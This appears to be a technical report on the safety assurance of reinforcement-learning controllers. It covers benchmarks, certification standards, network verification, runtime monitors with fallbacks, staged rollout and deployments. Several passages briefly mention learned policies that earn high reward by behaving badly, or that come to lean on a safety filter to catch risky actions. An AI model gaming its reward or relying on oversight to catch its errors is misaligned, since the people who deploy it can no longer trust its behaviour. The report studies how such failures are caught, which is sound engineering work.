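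Khilji and colleagues tested whether three of the best-known learned programs for data centres are harmed more than conventional ones by delayed data, unusual workloads or deliberately corrupted inputs. They registered nine predictions in advance that the learned program would be harmed more, and seven were wrong. Much of this apparently favourable result for RL was due to the weakness of the conventional programs used for comparison.

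The clearest case is an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. With a ten-second delay, the threshold rule that came with its simulator kept jumping between the minimum and maximum number of copies. Khilji and colleagues then wrote a controller equivalent to the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used software of this kind. Their controller ignores deviations of less than 10% and waits five minutes before removing copies.

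| Condition | RL's advantage over the threshold rule | RL's advantage over the Kubernetes-type controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Data ten seconds late | +965 | +23 |
| Unusually long tasks | −106 | −52 |
| Corrupted inputs | −91 | −37 |

A positive number means RL was cheaper. RL's advantage under delay shrank to about a fortieth of its earlier size, and RL lost in the other three conditions. The result also depended on how the Kubernetes-type controller was tuned. When that controller aimed to keep the machines at least 60% busy, it beat RL under delay too, but at its most cautious setting it lost by 62. A fair test should therefore use operators' actual settings and let operators tune their own controller before anyone sees the results.

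Outsiders cannot check the best-known result for Decima, a learned program for scheduling computing jobs. Its developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned conventional methods on a real cluster of 25 machines, but they released only the simulator, without the tuned methods. In the simulator, Khilji and colleagues found a 3% improvement over the strongest method supplied. Decima may well be good, since it also beat a better scheduler that they added.

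The study covers only three programs, all published between 2016 and 2019, and its simulators omit much of what happens in a real data centre. It is therefore stronger evidence of how researchers test learned controllers than of what today's RL can do. Research on traffic signals has a similar weakness, since many studies compare RL only with fixed-time control.

### What the safety standards cover

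Aviation has the most explicit guidance on RL, although that guidance did not cover RL until recently. EASA's Concept Paper on AI sets out the evidence the agency expects for learned systems. The second issue, which Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates to March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. EASA has since released a proposed third issue for consultation, which adds RL and a further level of AI.

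EASA's rules are further behind on RL than its guidance. In 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers. EASA plans to extend them to RL later.

The draft standard ARP6983, which EUROCAE will publish in Europe as ED-324, is narrower still. As presented in August 2025, its first issue covers only supervised learning, excludes systems that keep learning in service, and applies only up to development assurance level C. The two levels above C are for functions whose failure could kill people, so the standard would not cover the most critical controllers, however they were trained.

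SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish the first issue of the standard in June 2026 and to include RL in the second. In late October 2026, the EUROCAE working group's web page, *WG-114*, still listed the first issue as a draft due by the end of the year. A separate report on what the standard lacks for RL is due in June 2027.

These limits apply to the training method, so an RL policy falls outside the standard even if it is frozen and no longer learns. A network trained to copy an existing controller could fall inside it, because copying is supervised learning. Developers might therefore find it easier to use RL in the laboratory, then train a second network to imitate the result. The second network would technically meet the restriction, but its training examples would still contain any mistakes in the RL policy, so an assessor should ask where the examples came from. NASA likewise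 concentrated on fixed networks trained by supervised learning in a 2024 report on evidence for learned aircraft components.

The main standards for road vehicles have a broader scope. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, concerns AI in the safety-related electronics of production vehicles. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without human supervision should contain, and leaves the choice of technology to the developer. Neither is limited to supervised learning, so a developer could present an RL policy under either, but would still have to decide what evidence a reward function or a training simulator needs. Learning in service would be a problem in practice under UL 4600, because the safety case has to remain valid when the vehicle changes.

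### AMLAS-RL

The most detailed attempt to fill this gap is AMLAS-RL, from the University of York. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts York's AMLAS method, which guides developers in building a safety argument for a component trained by supervised learning, to RL. AMLAS-RL has six stages, and developers return to an earlier one if the evidence is insufficient.

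| Stage | What the developers do | What changes for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into requirements that engineers can test | Requirements describe sequences of actions, since one action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself |
| 3. Data | Specify the data for training and testing | Plans for training, internal testing and verification replace fixed data sets |
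| 4. Learning | Train several models and choose one | Developers design the reward and record it |
| 5. Verification | A separate team tests the chosen model | Tests look for policies that earn a high reward by behaving badly |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log its errors | The log records the sequence of events before each error |

The third stage changes most because the simulator generates the data during training. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and AMLAS-RL applies these conditions to the simulator and the training plan. For example, the simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, and training has to revisit important situations often enough. The verification team keeps its plan secret from the developers so that they cannot train the policy to pass the tests.

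#### The example

The York team tried the method on a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a target, past an obstacle and several zones that might damage its load. The vehicle had to reach the target in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in those zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached target | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
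|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Simplified mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The policy met all three requirements until the verifiers started it near the obstacle, where it missed two. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the third stage. The weakness did not show in the developers' average results, which is a good argument for having a separate team run its own tests.

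The evidence for the other results is weaker than it looks. With 60.2% success in 1,000 trials, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 58%, so the trials do not show that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The limit of 20 steps should also apply to every mission, but the test results include only averages. If half the missions took 6 steps and half took 26, the average would be 16, but half the missions would have exceeded the limit.

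The paper's formulas contain two apparent errors. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so hitting the obstacle would earn the vehicle 10 points. The formal requirements also swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the target". The results make sense, so these are probably misprints, but in a real project either mistake could ruin the training or the proof. A safety case for an RL policy should include an independent check of such formulas.

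The example leaves the hardest parts of the argument untested. Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so they do not have to show that it is credible. The policy failed verification, and the paper does not report a second attempt. There is also no existing controller to compare the policy with. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the task with a physical robot trained in simulation, which would be a much harder test of the method.

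### Verifying small networks

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network meets a requirement for every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. Suppose a tiny network sets the flow of insulin $u$, in units per hour, from the glucose level $g$ in mg/dL and its rate of change $r$ in mg/dL per minute:

$$h_1=\max\big(0,\;0.02(g-100)+0.5r\big),\quad h_2=\max\big(0,\;0.01(g-180)\big),\quad u=h_1+h_2.$$

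The pump must give no insulin when glucose is 70 or lower. If glucose is also steady or falling, the expression in $h_1$ is at most −0.6 and the one in $h_2$ at most −1.1. Both neurons then output zero, so the network gives no insulin for any such reading. But if glucose can rise by 2 mg/dL per minute, the expression in $h_1$ reaches $-0.6+1.0=0.4$. The network would then give 0.4 units per hour at a glucose of 70, which breaks the requirement. The engineers can retrain the network or add a rule that blocks the dose.

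Larger networks take more work because each neuron of this type can be active or inactive. A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, although a good program can rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex on networks of this size, which they had trained for a drone version of ACAS X. They proved some safety properties and found inputs that violated others. The 11-kilobyte insulin network in AIDANET would hold fewer than 3,000 weights at four bytes each, so it should be small enough to verify.

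Such a proof is much stronger than the evidence available for most conventional software, but it covers only what the network does with a given input. To prove that a patient's glucose never falls below 54, engineers would have to add a model of the patient, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. The method also works only for requirements that engineers can state in terms of the inputs. "Stop the insulin at 70" is easy to express, but nobody can define "a pedestrian is crossing" as limits on the pixels in a camera image.

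### Difficulties that other controllers share

Conventional controllers also depend on imperfect models, and a wrong model can lead a model predictive controller to a wrong action. Lademann, Clement and colleagues note in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that researchers often test both RL and model predictive control only in simulation. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* reports that the Darmstadt team has since run both on the real plant, along with a controller based on bidding between machines. Such a comparison can show whether a gap between simulation and reality is specific to RL or affects every controller that relies on the same model.

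Model predictive control still has an advantage over reinforcement learning (RL) for assurance because engineers can inspect its equations. If the model underestimates how fast a tank cools, they can correct one number. The same error in an RL simulator affects the policy indirectly, so correcting it means retraining the policy. Hand-written rules are even easier to inspect, but they can also fail in unforeseen ways, as TCAS II did.

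Opaque networks and untraceable weights are problems for all machine learning, and regulators already accept learned components in some medical devices and driver-assistance systems, so rejecting RL for these reasons alone would be inconsistent. The stronger objections concern its reward, its dependence on a simulator and its effect on which situations arise. Lademann and colleagues plan to rely less on a simulator by training on the plant's own records. That would remove one source of error, but the old controller's records would contain little information about the new ways of running the plant that RL is supposed to discover.

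## How can a learned controller be introduced without relying on it alone?

Engineers who cannot show that a learned controller is safe can still limit the harm it does. They can let a simpler controller overrule it, remove dangerous actions before it chooses, or give it control in small, reversible steps. Part of the safety case then rests on these safeguards, which are easier to check than the learned policy, but engineers still need some evidence about the policy itself.

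### A monitor and a fallback

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's actions while it operates and intervening before they cause harm. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers safely and updating them in operation. It adds a monitor and a fallback controller to the learned one, and repeats four steps many times a second:

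1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the process by the next check.
3. If the fallback could still recover from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, a switch gives control to the fallback.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the learned controller's whole job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system whose fallback can perform only one manoeuvre, predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

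ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, applies the same idea to functions too complex for normal certification methods. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the 2021 version and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. Developers must assure the monitor, switch and fallback to the level the aircraft's safety requires, but they can assure the learned controller to a lower level.

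The monitor does not depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again. This is useful for software that changes every few weeks, and may be the best way to assure the safety of controllers that learn in service. But retraining may change how often the monitor acts and which errors it misses, so developers still have to test the two together.

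### Switching in time

The monitor has to switch from the learned controller to the fallback while the fallback can still recover, which is before a safety limit is broken. A car heading for a wall at 160 km/h has not hit anything when it is half a metre away, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

Suppose a learned policy drives a shuttle at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the policy accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for those 0.4 seconds. The shuttle then needs

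$$10\times0.4+\tfrac12\times2\times0.4^2+\frac{(10+2\times0.4)^2}{2\times5}\approx4.2+11.7=15.8\text{ metres}.$$

The monitor must switch to the fallback when the obstacle is 15.8 metres away. A monitor that allowed only for the braking distance at the current speed would wait until the obstacle was 10 metres away, which is too late.

On a wet road, where the brakes slow the shuttle at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 23.6 metres to stop. If the monitor still assumes a dry road and switches at 15.8 metres, the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. The developers can use an opaque learned policy, but they have to know how well the brakes work.

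Insulin pumps are harder to safeguard because they cannot take back a dose. Suppose a patient's glucose is 120 mg/dL, 1.5 units of insulin are still active, and each unit will lower glucose by 40 mg/dL. Glucose will fall to 60 mg/dL even if the pump stops now. Waiting for a reading of 70 would be far too late, so a monitor has to count the active insulin and limit each dose in advance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) includes an artificial pancreas among its test cases.

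Engineers can work out the recoverable states in two ways. They can calculate the whole region before release, which makes the check very fast, but for complex processes the calculation may be impossible or produce a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the present state at every step, as Auto GCAS does. This works for more complex processes, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

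The second approach can make even an unverified fallback usable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. The program keeps the last plan that passed the check and follows it if a new plan fails the check. In one case study, neural networks avoided collisions between F-16s although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

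The old controller is a natural fallback, but a learned heating controller may hand over a tank colder than the old controller ever let it become. Engineers therefore need to test the old controller starting from such states too.

### Removing unsafe actions

An action mask, like the one on Interstate 24, removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the mask forbids the first. The program sets that action's probability to zero and scales up the others to 60% and 40%.

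A shield also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the water in a tank must not fall below 45 °C, it cools by 1 degree every ten minutes without heating, and a heat pump must stay off for 30 minutes once it stops. At 47 °C, a simple mask might let the policy switch the pump off because the water is still warm enough, but the water would cool to 44 °C before the pump could restart. A shield therefore forbids switching the pump off below 48 °C.

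A control barrier function does something similar for commands that vary continuously, such as acceleration. Engineers define a safety margin $h$ that is positive when the process is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may then use only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h.$$

The margin can shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly it may shrink.

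Ignoring delays, the shuttle's margin is its distance to the obstacle minus its braking distance. The table shows what the rule permits at 10 metres per second on a dry road, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Safety margin | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

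If the learned policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared from 30 metres away, the filter holds the speed constant instead. It changes the command only as much as necessary, whereas a Simplex switch would not intervene until the last moment and would then brake fully.

These methods require different knowledge of the process:

| Method | What engineers must know |
|---|---|
| Action mask | Which actions are forbidden in each state |
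| Shield | Which states can follow each action, and which of them are unsafe |
| Control barrier function | Equations for how the process responds, and the limits of its brakes or motors |
| Monitor and fallback | The states from which the fallback can recover |

All four also need a measurable definition of danger, as proofs about networks do.

A filter used in training can also make a policy worse at avoiding danger by itself. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that simulated satellites came to depend on their filter to take over in risky states unless the reward penalised interventions. Testers should count interventions as well as accidents, because a policy with no accidents but 50 interventions an hour may be relying on the filter to prevent them.

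#### A filter on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on barrier functions on a modified F-16 in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving more weight to the backup as the aircraft approached a limit. It completed all 14 tests and kept the aircraft between the 18,700-foot floor and the 22,700-foot ceiling.

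The measured g-force still exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter kept every command within the limits, but the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the modeled one. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, so engineers have to set the limits with a margin for the model's errors. The tests are good evidence that a filter can restrain a hostile controller, but fourteen tests are too few to establish a low failure rate.

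### How much does a monitor help?

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of these errors. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once every 100,000 hours.

But the same cause can defeat both. Fog may hide a pedestrian from the learned controller and from a monitor that uses the same camera. If $r$ is the error rate, $c$ the share of errors whose cause also defeats the monitor, and $m$ the share of the others that it misses, then dangerous errors get through at a rate of

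$$r\,[c+(1-c)\,m].$$

| Errors that also defeat the monitor | Share of other errors missed | One dangerous error gets through in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100,000 hours |
| 10% | 1% | 9,200 hours |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9,900 hours |
| 1% | 1% | 50,000 hours |

If the controller and monitor share a tenth of the controller's errors, the safety improvement falls from a hundredfold to about ninefold. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors then barely improves safety, while reducing the shared errors to 1% makes the system more than five times as safe. If there is money for only one improvement, it should therefore go toward a separate sensor for the monitor, to reduce the errors they share.

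Nuclear engineers also worry about software faults that affect every identical copy, so they use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026). *GURU* also warns that a network's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when conditions differ from its training data. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when it is needed most. A traffic signal's conflict monitor avoids much of this problem by measuring the voltages at the lamps.

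The fallback can fail as well. If it fails in 1% of takeovers, the 100,000 hours in the first row fall to about 50,000.

Developers also have to show that the monitor misses no more than 1% of dangerous errors. By the rule of three, they would need to see it catch about 300 of them without a miss. That many would take 300,000 hours to occur naturally, so developers have to create errors on purpose, in simulation or on a test track. The result then depends on which errors they choose, and the ones nobody thought of are the most likely to make both controllers fail.

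Simple monitors are easier to trust, but *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that the switching logic may itself need machine learning when it has to make decisions under uncertainty. Assuring the monitor would then be at least as hard as assuring the function it guards. This is a serious problem for driving, where even detecting an obstacle takes a learned vision system.

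### Introducing the controller in stages

In shadow running, the learned controller processes live data while the existing one stays in control, as in the Nashville team's two-month trial. Engineers can easily check whether the learned controller crashes, responds too slowly or proposes forbidden actions. They can also list where the two controllers disagree and have experts review the largest disagreements.

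Shadow running cannot show what the candidate's actions would have led to, because they never affect the world. Suppose a driving policy steers slightly to the right, enough to make the car drift 2 centimetres per second. While a human keeps the car centred in its lane, the log shows only a tiny disagreement each second. If the policy were in control, the car would be 60 centimetres off course after half a minute, unless the policy corrected the drift. The log cannot show whether it would, because the human never let the car drift.

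The next stage is often advisory use, in which an operator decides whether to follow each recommendation. The actions now have real effects, and the operator can stop the worst ones. But the results depend on both the program and the operator, as in the insulin trials, so engineers should examine every rejected recommendation before they remove the operator.

A limited release gives the learned controller control of a few units, in easy conditions and with tight limits on its actions. Testers should write the stopping rules beforehand, because a company that has already announced a launch may be tempted to explain away bad results. Suppose the existing controller causes 2 minor incidents per 1,000 hours. The learned controller runs in three stages of 1,000 hours each, and testers stop the trial if any stage reaches 6 minor incidents. If the learned controller is as safe as the existing one,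 there is about a 5% chance that they will stop the trial wrongly. If it causes three times as many incidents, there is a 55% chance that they will stop it in the first stage and a 91% chance that they will stop it by the end of the third. A separate rule can stop the trial after a single serious injury.

#### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the previous controller after a bad release. Engineers have to keep that version installed, make sure it still works with the current sensors and data formats, and practise switching back to it.

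Even a working controller can behave badly when it takes over. For example, if an idle proportional-integral-derivative controller has measured a temperature 2 degrees below its target for ten hours, it may open the heating valve fully as soon as it takes over, because it has been adding up the deviation all that time. Engineers prevent this by continually adjusting the idle controller's total so that its output matches the active controller's.

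Some companies automate part of the release decision with a gate, which is software that blocks an update if it fails its tests. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of safeguards for machine learning in general, including such gates, and found that relatively few had evaluated them in realistic operation. A gate can check only the measures someone has given it, so a regulator should ask about those measures as well as the gate.

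### Industrial deployments

Google introduced machine learning for cooling its data centres in two stages, first to advise operators and then to control the cooling. In 2016, a program from its subsidiary DeepMind recommended settings to the operators, and Google reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. By 2018, a successor controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible settings, and the program discarded settings for which the predictions were too uncertain. The local control system then checked the chosen settings against the operators' limits, and operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

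Google put the average saving from direct control at about 30%. Its operators had kept the program within a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Google made the comparison itself, and the program was closer to model predictive control than to learning by trial and error. In 2022, DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported tests of reinforcement learning (RL) on cooling systems at two other sites, with savings of about 9% and 13%. These lower figures are probably a better guide for an ordinary building that already has a reasonable controller.

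In Japan, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an RL policy control a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. The plant adopted the policy permanently the following year, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked well enough. The result is good evidence that RL can take over a difficult manual task, but it doesn't show that RL would beat a well-tuned automatic controller. Neither the Google nor the Japanese figures show how often a rare accident would occur.

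### Tests in the air and in space

In 2023, learned policies flew the same modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a conventional F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, but the US defence research agency DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

Several teams have since tested RL in space, where a control error on a small satellite won't hurt anyone. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), Stewart, Chapin and colleagues replaced the standard motion control of Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, with a neural network. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a learned controller that turned a small satellite, InnoCube, and compares it with the satellite's ordinary controller under the same conditions in orbit.

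In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) followed a staged plan for another small satellite. They ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. The processor tests revealed two faults that the simulations had missed. The policy sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and one calculation was wrong.

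In orbit, the policy had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it correctly stopped pointing at the target to avoid the Sun. A separate program that monitors the network's internal activity had begun to predict the loss of pointing about 350 seconds earlier.

This is encouraging, but the Sun approached slowly and predictably, and a sudden fault would be a harder test. The team left its results on the safety filter to a later paper, so the flight provides more evidence about the policy and the warning program than about whether the filter would have saved the satellite.

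### What the safeguards cost

A cautious monitor can cancel much of the gain from a learned controller. Suppose a learned heating controller saves 20% of the energy whenever it is in control, but the monitor switches to the old controller in cold weather, when the building uses 70% of its energy. The saving falls to 6%. If the shuttle's monitor is always set for a wet road, it brakes at 23.6 metres instead of 15.8, and in a busy street the learned policy may rarely be in control.

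Engineers can recover some of the gain by improving the fallback or measuring conditions better. A reliable sensor for wet roads would let the monitor use the shorter distance on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system that chooses between several fallbacks during operation, which enlarges the region where the learned controller can act. However, engineers then have to verify more fallbacks and the switching between them.

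To avoid needless interventions, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, they had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers decided from the results that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

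Needless interventions can also cause accidents. If the shuttle's monitor brakes hard without reason once every 10 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, the monitor adds one collision per 100,000 hours. Dangerous errors get past the monitor at the same rate in the most favourable row of the monitor table.

Rapid switching between controllers, known as chatter, wears out valves and brakes, and two controllers that are each stable alone can become unstable when they alternate. In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over, which prevents chatter but loses the learned controller's benefit. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the learned controller. With such a rule, the shuttle's monitor could switch to the fallback when an obstacle is 15.8 metres away and switch back only when it is 25 metres away,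 so that small movements around one threshold do not cause repeated switches.

Sources disagree about whether filters prevent chatter. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues say that filters based on barrier functions eliminate it, whereas Jäger and colleagues say that safety filters introduce it. The F-16 bounced gently near its altitude limits while the pilot pushed against the filter, so gradual intervention does not guarantee a smooth ride.

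A fallback that is seldom used may not work when needed. Traffic patterns change while the old signal plans stay the same, and unused valves seize up. Suppose a fallback fails unnoticed once every five years on average. If engineers test it once a year, it will be out of order about 9% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to less than 1%. A city could also run the old signal program one day a week to keep it working and to keep comparing it with the learned one.

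People make a poor fallback for rare errors. A supervisor who works 1,600 hours a year with a controller that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours will see one or two a year, and may have only seconds to react to each. As the controller improves, the supervisor gets less practice. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so the distracted driver was the only fallback.

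Runtime assurance is not always worthwhile. It adds parts that can fail, software that attackers can target and more evidence for the certifier to review. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. An operator who is satisfied with a simple existing controller may therefore do better to keep it than to replace it with a learned one and add safeguards.
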